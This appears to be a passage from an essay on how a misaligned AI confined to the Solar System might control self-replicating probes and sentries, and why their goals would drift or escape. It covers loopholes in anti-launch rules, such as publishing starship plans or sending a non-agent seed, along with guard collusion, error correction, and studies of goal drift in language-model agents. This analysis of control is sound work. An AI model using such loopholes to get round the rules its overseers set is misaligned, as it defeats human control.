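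*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a bound on the chance that agents which create further agents will violate a safety condition. The bound discounts the future, and an ordinary discount rate gives almost no weight to a failure a million years after launch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves the preservation of safety measures outside its scope.

Hudson's proof assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, but Hudson leaves open what counts as creating an agent, which is a serious gap for a rule about leaving Earth. *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that an imperfect definition of a subagent could lead an AI to build one that falls just outside it. If a rule forbids the AI to launch agents, it could publish the plans for a starship and let people build it. It could also launch something that is not yet an agent. A commenter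 under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagined shooting a tiny seed across the galaxy and sending its instructions after it by laser. Designers could add a penalty for each trick, but Soares and colleagues consider this approach generally unsatisfactory because the AI would still have a reason to look for tricks that nobody has listed.

The AI might also be unable to ensure that its machines keep the rule, even if it wants them to. One commenter under *The subagent problem is really hard* pointed out that people who build AI are also trying to create subagents, and are finding it very hard. A misaligned AI is the product of such a failure. It may be much more skilled than its makers, but its probes would have to keep the rule for far longer.

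The third rule avoids the problem of definition because it covers anything that leaves, whoever built it. It also requires the AI to police everyone. An AI that wants to minimize the chance of departures will want sentries, and some of them may work best outside the boundary they guard. Nobody chooses the wording of a misaligned AI's goals, so a theory that such AIs keep the sky empty has to explain why their goals would so often resemble the third rule, or at least a version of the second without loopholes.

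### Guarding the guards

Neptune is about four light hours from Earth. If a sentry there saw a starship pass at a quarter of the speed of light and asked Earth for orders, the ship would travel fifteen times the distance from Earth to the Sun before the reply arrived. The sentry therefore has to decide for itself, and it needs a weapon that can destroy a starship. But the AI already had reason to fear distant, armed machines that act on their own. If the AI posts a second sentry to watch the first, it has the same reason to fear the second. MIRI, the research institute where Soares and Fallenstein worked, uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the general problem that an agent made of parts can have adversaries inside itself as well as outside.

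How much this matters depends on whether the guards fail independently. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of turning against the AI. If the failures are independent, the chance that three guards all turn is one in a billion, and a fourth is hardly worth adding. But guards of the same design share flaws. If whatever turns one also turns the others, three guards are no safer than one.

Guards can also watch each other, so that every guard is watched. In the analysis by Sandberg and colleagues, a call for help spreads through a settled domain at the speed of light, and the forces that can respond grow with the square of the time since the call. A single rebel would soon be overwhelmingly outnumbered. But if all the guards had the same flaw, perhaps none would respond.

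The simplest way to end the regress is to keep the sentries close. If the AI can watch a sentry from home and destroy it if necessary, the sentry is still inside the home region and is not an offshoot. A closer boundary also needs fewer sentries. If each can watch a fixed area of the boundary, a boundary a hundred times farther out needs ten thousand times as many.

A sentry sent beyond the home region is safer if it cannot reproduce, because if it turns traitor it is only a single hostile machine with limited fuel and no descendants. The limit should be physical, such as having no tools for mining or smelting, since a machine clever enough to hunt starships could probably work out how to build a factory. Frequent visits home also help, because the AI can compare the sentry's memory with a stored record and scrap the machine if something is wrong. But a sentry that returns every ten years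 could desert just after a visit and, at a tenth of the speed of light, be a light year away before it was due back.

None of these limits works well for a sentry many light years away that has to last as long as the Sun, because it will need spare parts and eventually a replacement. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a system that keeps adding backup copies, even very slowly, has some chance of lasting forever. But a sentry that can build its own backups is close to being a replicator. The AI could instead send replacements from home, but it would have to keep sending them for billions of years. An escort aboard a departing starship would be just as far beyond the AI's control.

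### Cargo ships, sleepers and enforcement probes

The AI could try to get the benefits of space without leaving anything there. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes this for human governments, arguing that they could not govern colonies beyond the nearest few stars. A government would send missions to extract a star system's resources and ship them home. These missions would either be unable to found a self-sufficient settlement or be ones the government can trust not to. The post accepts that this would waste resources and that the equipment would be harder to defend than a settlement.

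It also suggests that such missions would be particularly attractive if the machinery could copy itself and go on to other stars. That would remove the main safeguard, leaving only trust that the machinery would not expand for its own ends.

Transport losses depend on how fast the AI ships a load home. If the rocket's exhaust leaves at one percent of the speed of light, a load that sets out at a tenth of the speed of light has to burn all but about 45 grams of every tonne of its own mass as propellant, and slowing down would take more. At a thousandth of the speed of light, more than 900 kilograms of every tonne would remain after setting out, but the trip from the nearest star would take over four thousand years. An AI with a billion-year task could easily wait that long.

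A few slow cargo ships would be hard for anyone to see, but moving matter between galaxies would be visible because the engines would turn a fraction of the mass of whole galaxies into radiation. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization that spread at the speed of light and sent everything home could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, but would use up more than nine tenths of the matter within reach in the process.

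Their own proposal, the aestivation hypothesis, would be much harder to detect. Aestivation is the summer equivalent of hibernation. On this hypothesis, early civilizations spread widely long ago and are now mostly inactive, saving their resources until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. Meanwhile, autonomous machines guard the domain. They keep parts of the civilization from starting early and stop invaders and young civilizations from wasting its resources. They might plausibly enforce a ban on launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonization. The guards could be few and inconspicuous, so a sky that looks empty could still be guarded.

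A home-bound AI could not simply adopt this system. The hypothesis assumes that the civilization has already expanded over a large volume, has solved its coordination problems, and can hold the volume against rivals. It has guards throughout the volume because it expanded first. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a civilization could aestivate without expanding, but they say that this would not explain the empty sky, since less patient civilizations would still be free to spread. A home-bound AI would also leave them free to spread, because guards around Earth can stop departures from Earth but not from other stars.

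Gertz imagines a galaxy-wide network of small probes. He thinks biological aliens would find it almost impossible to settle other stars but could send out probes to relay communications and enforce a law as short as "you move—you die". Founding even one colony around another star might count as proof that a civilization spreads like a virus, and the probes would then destroy it at once. The law would protect the galaxy from anything that multiplies without limit, including replicators that would eventually consume all its useful matter.

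The probes would have to be in place before the first offender set out, so the network would itself be an expansion, though an almost invisible one. It might not need replicators. A factory in one star system that launched a probe every second would take about 3,200 years to launch a hundred billion, roughly one for every star on a low estimate of the galaxy's total. At ten tonnes each, they would need about as much material as an asteroid ten kilometres across. If each probe lasted ten million years, about one launch an hour would replace the losses.

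A home-bound AI that worried only about departures from Earth would have no use for such a network unless something had already escaped. If it did want one, it could keep the probes from reproducing by building them all at home. Most of the probes would be thousands of light years away, so if one changed sides, the AI would have to rely on neighbouring probes to deal with it. If the AI let the probes copy themselves to reduce the number of launches, one that changed sides could start the kind of spread the network was meant to stop.

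## How the goals of self-copying machines change

Suppose that a home-bound AI does let its machines copy themselves. It builds a replicator to mine asteroids and gives it a rule never to go farther from the Sun than the asteroid belt. A thousand generations later, one of its descendants sets off for another star. The rule could have failed in at least five ways:

1. Copying error: a machine got one digit of the rule wrong when it copied its design, and its offspring had a limit a hundred times wider.
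2. Selection: machines with looser limits found more rock, built more copies and came to outnumber the rest.
3. Learning: a machine kept finding better ore farther out, until the search for ore outweighed the limit.
4. Redesign: a machine rewrote its control software to work in the cold beyond Jupiter and left the rule out, on purpose or by oversight.
5. Capture: settlers who wanted a way to the stars broke into a machine and gave it new instructions.

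Error correction means storing information with enough redundancy that a machine can find and undo accidental changes. It can stop copying errors because it detects differences between a copy and the original, but it does much less to stop goals from changing in other ways.

Selection works only where machines differ, but it can quickly make a rare difference common. Suppose one machine in a million has a looser limit and leaves three working copies per generation, while the others leave two. The looser machines will equal the rest in number after about 34 generations. Error correction could remove the differences caused by copying errors, but selection would continue because learning, redesign and capture also make machines differ. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, compared replicators to tame animals, which go wild or die out unless people keep selecting them.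 An AI could do this selecting only inside its home region.

What a machine learns is lost with it unless it passes its memories to its copies, rather than building each one from the original design. When memories are passed on, lessons build up over the generations, and error correction preserves them as faithfully as it preserves the rule. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), Ellery and Eiben propose safeguards for self-replicating machines on the Moon, including fixing the connections in each machine's neural network so that it cannot learn on the job. They admit that this is awkward because no two of their analogue circuits come out exactly alike, so the connections need some adjustment to suit the hardware.

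Error correction does not prevent a machine from redesigning itself on purpose, because the machine can also update the stored copies it checks against. A machine that wanted to keep its old goal would make such changes carefully, but it would still face its maker's problem of how to build another agent that keeps the same rule.

An outsider who understands how a machine checks its design can make changes that pass the check. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, is better protection, but someone with physical access to the machine could replace the part that checks signatures. Foresight's *Self-replicating machines and risk* therefore lists hijacking as a separate danger from runaway copying. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) describes a close biological parallel in detail. A retrovirus inserts its genes into its host's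 DNA, and the host's cells then copy them along with their own. About 8% of the human genome consists of the remains of such viruses.

### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

The argument over whether replicators would stay under control began as an argument about aliens. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler reasoned that if any civilization had ever launched a single interstellar replicator, the replicator's descendants would have reached every star by now. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) collects estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy, which range from 4 million to 300 million years. Since no such probe seems to be here, Tipler concluded that no other civilization exists.

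Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that wise civilizations would never build such machines, because sooner or later a mutation would remove the limits on a probe's reproduction. Its descendants might then destroy their makers or turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Centauri Dreams points out that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler did. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) says their argument implies that the probes would consume the galaxy within 150 generations, or about a million years. After 150 doublings, one machine would have about 10^45 descendants, more than the galaxy's mass in kilograms.

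This reply claims that mutation will eventually defeat any limit, and that every civilization will therefore hold back. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, rejects the second claim for a reason like Hanson's: a very small group could eventually build a fleet of probes in defiance of everyone else. A home-bound AI is a single agent, so it could hold back more reliably than a civilization could, though others on Earth might not hold back.

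On the first claim, Tipler had already conceded in his original paper that mutation was a danger. He argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can build in restrictions so deep that no mutant would ever start working. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a number calculated from the whole design, might be enough. A new machine would recalculate it before starting up and stay switched off if the result didn't match.

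Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj had argued against this in a letter in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of replies to Tipler published in March 1982. They expected the probes to turn on one another for parts, since another probe is a richer and handier source than bare rock. Only the code that probes use to recognise their own kind would prevent this, and it would break down in time. They argued that making it infallible would take infinite energy. That may be so, but Tipler's argument only requires failures to be so rare that none is likely to occur before the probes have filled the galaxy.

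Wiley thinks engineers could achieve this, and draws comparisons with computer memory and cancer. Each bit in an ordinary memory chip is a tiny leaking store of charge that the computer has to refill thousands of times a second, yet undetected errors are extremely rare. A human body goes through roughly 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, about 100,000 times as many as the 100 billion or so copies needed to visit every star in the galaxy, yet many people never get cancer. Wiley therefore puts the risk of a runaway probe somewhere in the galaxy at about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, even if engineers do no better than evolution did.

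The cancer comparison ignores the length of the design. The human genome holds about six billion bits. If a replicator's design has 10^15 bits, then making 100 billion copies of it means copying about as many bits as a human body does in a lifetime. By that measure the two risks are similar, and Ellery's 2022 paper attributes around 30% of deaths in developed countries to cancer. A tumour also dies with its host, whereas a runaway probe can go on multiplying. Tipler's case therefore depends on engineers doing far better than biology, as Wiley expects them to. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) takes the same view, because such machines would be carefully designed and living things were not designed at all.

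Wiley also thinks that people who fear mutant probes are picturing today's spacecraft with copying machinery attached. He argues that a truly advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a human and would notice if one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. He says that if the runaway scenario seems absurd for a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, it should seem equally absurd for probes.

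The test works for cancer-like growth but gives the opposite answer for goals. Brilliant and wise humans who explored the galaxy for a million years would almost certainly end up with different goals from the people who sent them, even without any copying errors. Intelligence makes a probe better at spotting defective offspring, but also better at learning and redesigning itself.

### Voting over several copies

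A checksum only detects errors, and machines that copy a long design must also repair them. Suppose that the design has 10^15 bits and that the machinery gets one bit in 10^12 wrong each time it copies the design. Each new machine then has about 1,000 errors. If one error is enough to keep a machine switched off, essentially none of the new machines will start, and the lineage ends with its first member.

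The simplest way to correct errors is to store the design several times and take a majority vote on every bit. Let p be the chance that a given bit is wrong in one stored copy, here 10^-12. With three independent copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two have an error at the same place. Three pairs could fail together, so the chance is about 3p^2, or 3 × 10^-24. Over the whole design, this gives an expected 3 × 10^-9 errors per new machine. With five copies, at least three must fail at the same place. There are ten ways to choose three out of five, so the chance per bit is about 10p^3, or 10^-35, which gives an expected 10^-20 errors per machine.

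The danger from a whole lineage is the error rate per machine multiplied by the number of machines the lineage builds and by the share of errors that leave a working machine with its limits removed. The table is based on the assumptions that a lineage builds 10^11 machines, about one for every star in the galaxy, and that one error in a million has this effect.

| Stored copies of the design | Expected errors per machine | Expected errors in the whole lineage | Expected machines that work without their limits |
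|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10^14 | 100 million |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-9 | 300 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 10^-20 | 10^-9 | 10^-15 |

The first row is too pessimistic, because few machines would work at all with 1,000 errors, and those errors would also build up from one generation to the next. But the other two rows support Tipler. Two extra copies of the design reduce the expected number of runaways in a galaxy from 100 million to about 1/3,000, and another two make it negligible.

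The share of one in a million is only a guess, and it depends on the design. If the limit is a single 100-bit number, and only an error in those bits can loosen it, the share is one in 10^13. If thousands of faults in the sensors or the navigation software would also let the machine wander, the share is much higher. Ellery and Eiben raise the possibility of making a design so brittle that every mutation ruins it. In experiments with Avida, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete, there were some self-copying sequences for which every mutation destroyed the ability to copy. If designers could achieve the same in a physical machine, the share would fall to zero.

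The result also depends on how often the machine compares its stored copies. Space radiation damages stored designs during a voyage, and Science Frontiers, summarizing the 1982 letters, mentions the worry that such damage could alter a probe's objectives. Suppose a machine compares its copies only on arrival, when radiation has already flipped one bit in a million in each. A vote over three copies then leaves about 3,000 errors, and even a vote over five leaves one error in every hundred machines. The machine therefore has to compare and repair its copies many times during the voyage.

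Ellery and Eiben describe codes that protect the design with less memory than repeating it in full, by adding check bits calculated from the data. One of the simplest, a Hamming code, adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven. Designers can nest one code inside another to reach as low an error rate as they like. The resources needed grow only in proportion to the number of zeros in the error rate, so cutting errors from one in a billion to one in a billion billion roughly doubles them. This is the best answer to the Nadj letter, because designers can keep making failures rarer even if a machine that never fails is impossible.

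Ellery and Eiben report that spacecraft routinely achieve one error in 10^9 bits, and they would like one in 10^15 for a population of up to a million machines on the Moon. Even at that lower rate, a design of 10^15 bits would have about one error per machine. They recommend keeping five copies of each machine's genes, modeled on the Space Shuttle's five computers, and adding several layers of coding.

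### Faults that every copy shares

All these figures assume that the stored copies fail independently. Suppose instead that one raw error in a million affects the same bit in every copy at once. Shared errors then occur at a rate of 10^-18 per bit, or one in every thousand machines, and no vote can detect them because all the copies agree. A lineage of 10^11 machines would have 100 million such errors. If one in a million of these removes the limits, about 100 machines would operate without them, however many copies each machine stores.

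Copies could share errors because, for example, they sit in the same kind of memory chip, with the same weakness, or because a burst of radiation damages them all. The most serious fault would be in the voting circuit, because a circuit that miscounts writes its mistake into every copy, and later votes then preserve it. A machine that loses its error correction altogether also passes the loss on, so in the example above its descendants would go back to 1,000 errors each. Ellery's 2022 paper describes the equivalent in human cells, where damage to certain repair genes can raise the mutation rate a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

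Designers can make shared faults rarer by keeping the copies in different kinds of hardware and by having several voting circuits check one another. But each machine gets all of this equipment from a single parent, which builds it with the same tools. Voting also can't correct a mistake the AI made when it wrote the original design, because every copy contains that mistake from the start.

Ellery has become more confident over time. In 2019, Ellery and Eiben wrote that divergence seemed inevitable in a growing population of replicators, and suggested that error correction may have "slowed evolution rather than halted it". They warned that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control. In 2025, Ellery wrote that layers of error correction and a cap on the number of generations can prevent the mutations that drive divergence. The arithmetic supports the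 later view for independent copying errors, but the earlier view for shared faults, learning, redesign and capture. Neither paper claims that error correction can stop the last three.

### Lineages that wear out

Some errors leave a replicator's stored design unchanged. Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that such errors could explain why no replicator has arrived. His model comes from research on ageing. Cells build proteins with tiny machines called ribosomes, which are partly protein themselves, so they make parts of new ribosomes. If ribosomes work too inaccurately, each generation makes a worse one until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate instead settles at a stable level, and living cells normally operate above this threshold.

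A replicator's tools also build the next generation's tools. A slightly crooked drill makes slightly crooked parts for the next drill, and the machines can deteriorate without a single bit of the design changing. Kowald illustrates this with a toy model. A machine of generation n has a level of function

S(n) = q^n,

where q is the share of function that survives each round of copying. The time it takes to build a copy is

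T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d),

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the level at which copying stops altogether. Kowald lets each generation lose 5% of its function (q = 0.95), sets S_d at 10%, and starts with a copying time of 500 years. The stars are five light years apart and the probes travel at one percent of the speed of light.

The probes slow down from the first generation on. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. Copying stops after about 45 generations, so the lineage never gets beyond 225 light years. Without the loss of function, it would reach that distance in 45,000 years. Many civilizations could therefore exist, each inside its own small sphere of probes, without any probe having reached the Sun.

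In this model, a lineage always breaks down eventually if q is less than one, but how far it travels first depends heavily on q. To cross the 100,000 light years of the galaxy in steps of five light years, a lineage needs 20,000 generations. With the same stopping level, it would have to lose less than about one part in 9,000 of its function each generation. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid this breakdown altogether, as cells do, but argues that they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy requires more checking and equipment, which slows copying. Even engineers who had abolished ageing would live only about a thousand years on average, so he expects them to want quick results from nearby stars and to choose a faster, slightly less accurate design.

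This argument does not carry over well to an AI, whose plans may run for billions of years. A home-bound AI might still choose careless copying for another reason, to make its machines die out before they get far. But a lineage that lasts 45 generations and spreads 225 light years could visit something like 200,000 stars. That is small compared with the galaxy, and perhaps impossible to see from another one, but the AI would hardly consider it contained. Careless copying could also damage whatever keeps a machine within its limits long before it stops the machine from reproducing.

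Ellery argued in 2025 that precise measurement and calibration can keep a self-copying machine's hardware true to its design. This is plausible because some standards don't wear out. Atoms of a given kind emit light at the same wavelengths around every star, so a machine can measure its parts against those wavelengths instead of its parent's worn tools. It may still depart from the design, but its errors need not add to those of earlier generations.

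Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies. This limits the individual machine but not necessarily its lineage, which still doubles every generation if each machine makes two sound copies before it fails.

### Lineages that eat their ancestors

The Nadj family's suggestion that probes would eat one another came up again in 2005, when Chyba and Hand proposed that mutant predators might keep the number of probes down. Wiley doubted that predators could stop the spread, because they would be no faster than their prey and could never catch the probes in front.

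Forgan tested the idea with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey. He placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy thought most suitable for life, joined them in a network, and gave each star its own population of prey R and predators P, both counted in thousands:

dR/dt = b_R R (1 − R/K) − d_R R P + arrivals − departures

dP/dt = b_P R P − d_P P + arrivals − departures

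Prey copy themselves at the rate b_R, predators destroy them at the rate d_R, and a star's resources can support K prey. Predators multiply only by consuming prey, at the rate b_P, and fail at the rate d_P. More probes travel between stars that are close together.

In the main run, every star could support 20,000 prey, so the whole network could hold 10 million. The populations rose and fell in cycles of about nine million years before settling. Without traffic between stars, the equations give about 1,000 prey and 430 predators at each star. The predators therefore hold the prey to 5% of the maximum, which still leaves about half a million across the network. Forgan then varied how fast prey copied themselves, how many each star could support, and how readily they left. The cycles changed, and in some runs they never died away, but large numbers of prey always survived. When he cut traffic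 between the stars to a millionth of its earlier level, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle and ended with nearly the same totals.

In the model, resources never run out and stars don't move. Populations in such equations can also recover after falling below a single probe, when real ones would have died out. Forgan argues that a star system has enough debris to make exhaustion very slow, and that his other simplifications would not change the result. He concludes that predators do not solve the Fermi paradox.

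Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, agree with this conclusion but think that Forgan's predators are unrealistic. A fox cannot live on grass, but a probe that has started to eat other probes can presumably still mine asteroids. They therefore let x be the number of ancestors and y the number of mutants, and write

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

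dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx.

The ancestors copy themselves at rate α, lose members to the mutants at rate β, and turn into mutants at rate B. The mutants gain from eating ancestors at rate δ and fail at rate γ. They also grow from ordinary materials, which is represented by the term Ay and is not in Forgan's model. Chen and colleagues assume that ancestors reproduce faster than they mutate (α > B) and that mutants can grow on ordinary materials alone (A > γ).

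The mutants then take over. Their numbers rise even if they never catch an ancestor, because A − γ is positive. The ancestors' growth rate is α − B − βy, which becomes negative once y exceeds (α − B)/β. In the main example, α is 1, β is 0.5, γ is 0.2, δ is 0.1, A is 0.95 and B is 0.01. The ancestors start to decline once y passes 1.98, while the mutants keep growing at a rate of at least 0.75. The total number of machines therefore keeps growing exponentially, at a rate not far below that of a lineage that never mutated. The outcome is the same if mutation happens only once and B is zero afterwards. Presumably new mutants later replace these.

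If mutants can eat only ancestors, so A is zero, exponential growth stops and the two populations cycle or settle at fixed numbers. Chen and colleagues think such a specific mutation is unlikely, but warn that a kill code tied to a probe's ability to recognise its own kind might make it more likely.

The model leaves out distance, so every mutant can reach every ancestor. Across real distances, ancestors already on their way to new stars might stay ahead of the mutants, as Wiley argued, and survive at the edge of the expansion. The model is therefore better evidence that predators cannot stop an expansion than that the original machines would disappear everywhere.

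Kowald and Chen reach opposite conclusions because they assume different effects of error. In Kowald's model, every copy is a little worse than its parent, so every branch of the lineage declines. Chen's mutants eat something different but reproduce nearly as well as the originals. Real errors would have both effects, and a lineage survives if enough of its copies avoid the harmful errors. Suppose each machine makes ten copies and only one in five works perfectly. Each machine then leaves two perfect copies, so the number of perfect machines doubles every generation. If fewer than one in ten copies are perfect and the defects build up, the lineage breaks down.

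Kowald leaves out this kind of selection, because all the machines of one generation in his model are equally worn. If some were more accurate, their descendants would last longer and eventually make up most of the lineage. A design that is expected to wear out is therefore a poor safeguard for a home-bound AI, because the machines that remain are those best able to reproduce, whether or not they still follow the rule about the asteroid belt.

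### The same design in new surroundings

A machine's rule can also fail when its design has been copied perfectly. Suppose the AI's mining replicators are to build a copy only if they detect fewer than 100 others nearby. In the asteroid belt, this keeps the population steady. If a collision throws one of them into an empty region with plenty of rock, it detects no others and starts copying. Its copies do the same wherever they end up alone, so the same rule that held the population at 100 in the belt now causes it to spread across the Solar System.

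Rules that mention home are especially likely to fail. "Stay within three times Earth's distance from the star" keeps a machine near the Sun only while the Sun is the nearest star. "Obey signals from Earth" has no effect where the signals are too faint to receive. The AI could write better rules, but it would have to foresee the situations its machines might face, and the number of these grows as the machines travel farther and last longer.

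Living cells can behave very differently even when their stored information is the same. Nerve cells and liver cells in one body, for example, have nearly identical DNA. Ellery notes in a 2022 paper that chemical tags on DNA can switch off tumour-suppressing genes as effectively as a mutation would. The tags don't alter the sequence, so a check of the sequence alone would miss the change.

Present language-model agents can drift in a similar way, since the numbers that make up the model usually stay fixed while it works. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading task and then exposed them to competing goals. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some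 degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models and found that most resisted direct pressure, but many drifted when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. These experiments tested present systems on short tasks and give no rate of drift for purpose-built machines over millions of years.

A home-bound AI could avoid much of this drift by keeping its replicators simple and using them only in places it knows well. A machine with fixed software that mines one kind of asteroid can do little to learn or redesign itself, and the AI can test it beforehand in nearly every situation it will meet. A replicator sent to other stars has to cope with unforeseen ores, temperatures and accidents, light years from anyone who could advise it. The AI would have to let it learn and change its own design, and error correction would then preserve those changes in later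 copies.

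## When an escaped lineage can no longer be stopped

A home-bound AI can correct a drifting machine only while it can still reach it. An offshoot has escaped for good, and begun an expansion, only if four conditions all hold:

1. It is out of reach, so that nothing the AI sends can recall, disable or catch it before it reproduces.
2. It survives the journey.
3. It can reproduce where it arrives.
4. Its descendants keep spreading.

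A colony that never launches a ship of its own changes only one star system. If each of the four conditions had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, one departure in sixteen would start an expansion.

### Catching a ship on the way

Suppose a ship leaves for a star D light years away at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. It arrives after D/v years. A pursuer that sets out t years later at speed w reaches the same star t + D/w years after the ship's departure. To catch the ship on the way, it has to get there sooner than the ship would, so

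t < D (1/v − 1/w).

The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.24 light years away.

| Speed of the ship | Speed of the pursuer | Latest start if the ship is going to Proxima Centauri | Latest start if the ship is going 100 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 21 years | 500 years |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 4.2 years | 99 years |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 14 days | 11 months |

The time is counted from the ship's departure, so it must also cover noticing the launch and preparing the pursuer. A ship that may be pursued should therefore fly fast and stop at the nearest usable star. Pursuit also takes more energy than flight. A pursuer at 99% of the speed of light carries about 39 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as a ship at half the speed of light, though an AI that can use the Sun's output could easily supply that to a small interceptor.

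A radio command or a laser beam travels at the speed of light, so w is 1. This extends the limit for a ship travelling to Proxima Centauri at 0.99 of light speed from 14 days to about 16. But a command works only if the ship obeys it, and a beam has to hit the ship. If the ship is a light year away, the AI sees where it was a year ago, and the beam takes at least another year to arrive. In two years, a sideways acceleration of a millionth of Earth's gravity moves a ship about 20 million kilometres. A pursuer that can steer is better, because it can correct its course as it gets closer.

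Sometimes the AI can do better by waiting. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, studies the risk that a faster probe launched later will overtake an earlier one. Between a steam locomotive of 1804 and Voyager 1, the top speed of human vehicles doubled about every 15 years. Heller does not claim that this will continue, but works out what would follow if it did. If a trip takes τ years at today's speed, a probe launched t years from now arrives in

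t + τ / 2^(t/15) years.

If a trip would take 100 years for a probe launched today, waiting 33 years before launch gives the shortest total of waiting and travel time, about 55 years. A ship on a century-long voyage is therefore in danger from pursuers designed after it left. If the trip takes less than about 22 years, waiting never helps, because the improvements come too slowly to make up for the delay. Reaching Proxima Centauri in 22 years requires about a fifth of the speed of light. If the AI starts with ships no better than the settlers' and improves them at this rate, it will never overtake settlers who leave at that speed or faster.

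Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about whole colonies in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. While the home economy is still growing or innovating quickly, richer and more advanced forces can set out later and overrun defiant colonists. Once growth slows, this becomes much harder. An AI that has already invented everything useful can catch a ship only if it reacts quickly or the people leaving have worse technology.

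### Arriving late

A pursuer that misses the ship may still arrive before the settlers send out ships of their own. If the settlers need S years after landing to launch them, the limit becomes D (1/v − 1/w) + S. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) uses 100 years for this delay in some of its estimates. With that delay, the pursuer of the fastest ship in the table would have a century instead of two weeks.

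But the pursuer would now have to slow down, which the formula ignores, and find every machine in a star system. If the machines double in number every year, one becomes about a million in twenty years. Some could be hidden in comets. Hanson expects that even a moderately developed settlement could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to capture it. He allows that weapons fired from a distance might destroy a settlement without using too many resources, which would be enough for an AI that doesn't want to use the place. If such weapons didn't work, the pursuer would have to build an army from local materials. It would then be a replicator itself, light years from home, with all the risks of drift that the AI was trying to avoid.

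If the settlers have already sent ships to other stars, the AI needs hunters that can spread as well. Hunters no faster than the settlers would never reach the frontier, as Wiley argued about mutant predators, and a hunter that gains on the settlers in one direction does nothing about the others. Faster hunters could catch the frontier, at a distance given by the pursuit formula:

distance = t / (1/v − 1/w),

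where v and w are now average speeds that include stops. Suppose the settlers spread at 5% of the speed of light, and the hunters start a thousand years later and spread at 6%. They catch the frontier 300 light years from home, by which time there are several hundred thousand stars to search. The AI would have created an expansion of its own in order to end someone else's.

What remains afterwards depends on what the hunters consume. Hunters that can also mine asteroids would replace the original lineage and keep spreading, like the mutants that Chen and colleagues modelled. Hunters that consume only other machines would leave some of their prey alive, as Forgan's predators did. In the simplest predator-prey equations, the number of prey rises and falls around a level equal to the hunters' failure rate divided by the rate at which they gain from each encounter, so more durable hunters leave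 fewer survivors. With luck, the AI might clear a few star systems completely, but it would be much less likely to clear all of them at once.

### Why one settlement is not yet an expansion

A lineage that nobody pursues can still die out. Victorian mathematicians studied a similar problem when they asked whether aristocratic surnames would disappear. Suppose each settlement founds a random number of others before it dies or stops launching ships, and let R be the average. Let q be the chance that a lineage started by one settlement eventually dies out. If the settlement founds k others, all k of their lineages must die out too, which has a chance of q^k. Adding up the possibilities gives

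q = p_0 + p_1 q + p_2 q^2 + p_3 q^3 + …,

where p_k is the chance that a settlement founds exactly k others. If it launches many ships, each with a small and independent chance of success, the number of successes follows a Poisson distribution, and the equation becomes

q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

q = 1 always satisfies this equation, but if there is a smaller solution, that is the chance of extinction. If R is 1 or less, there is no smaller solution and the lineage is certain to die out. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* uses the same rule to calculate the chance that a disease outbreak ends by itself.

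| Average number of settlements each one founds (R) | Chance that a lineage from one settlement survives | Chance if ten settlements start independently | Share of new settlements the AI must stop to end the expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | More than 0.999 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.80 | Almost 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.94 | Almost 1 | 67% |

A lineage with R = 0.9 produces ten settlements on average, including the first, and then dies out. A lineage with R = 1.1 will probably die out too if it starts from one settlement, but probably not if it starts from ten. The AI therefore has the best chance of stopping a lineage early, when there are few settlements and any it fails to stop may die out by chance.

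The last column follows from the same reasoning. Hunters can end an expansion by stopping a share of 1 − 1/R of the settlements from founding others, which brings R down to 1. They don't have to destroy every settlement, just as vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everyone. But they have to reach this share wherever the lineage is spreading, because any region they miss keeps its old R and can repopulate the others.

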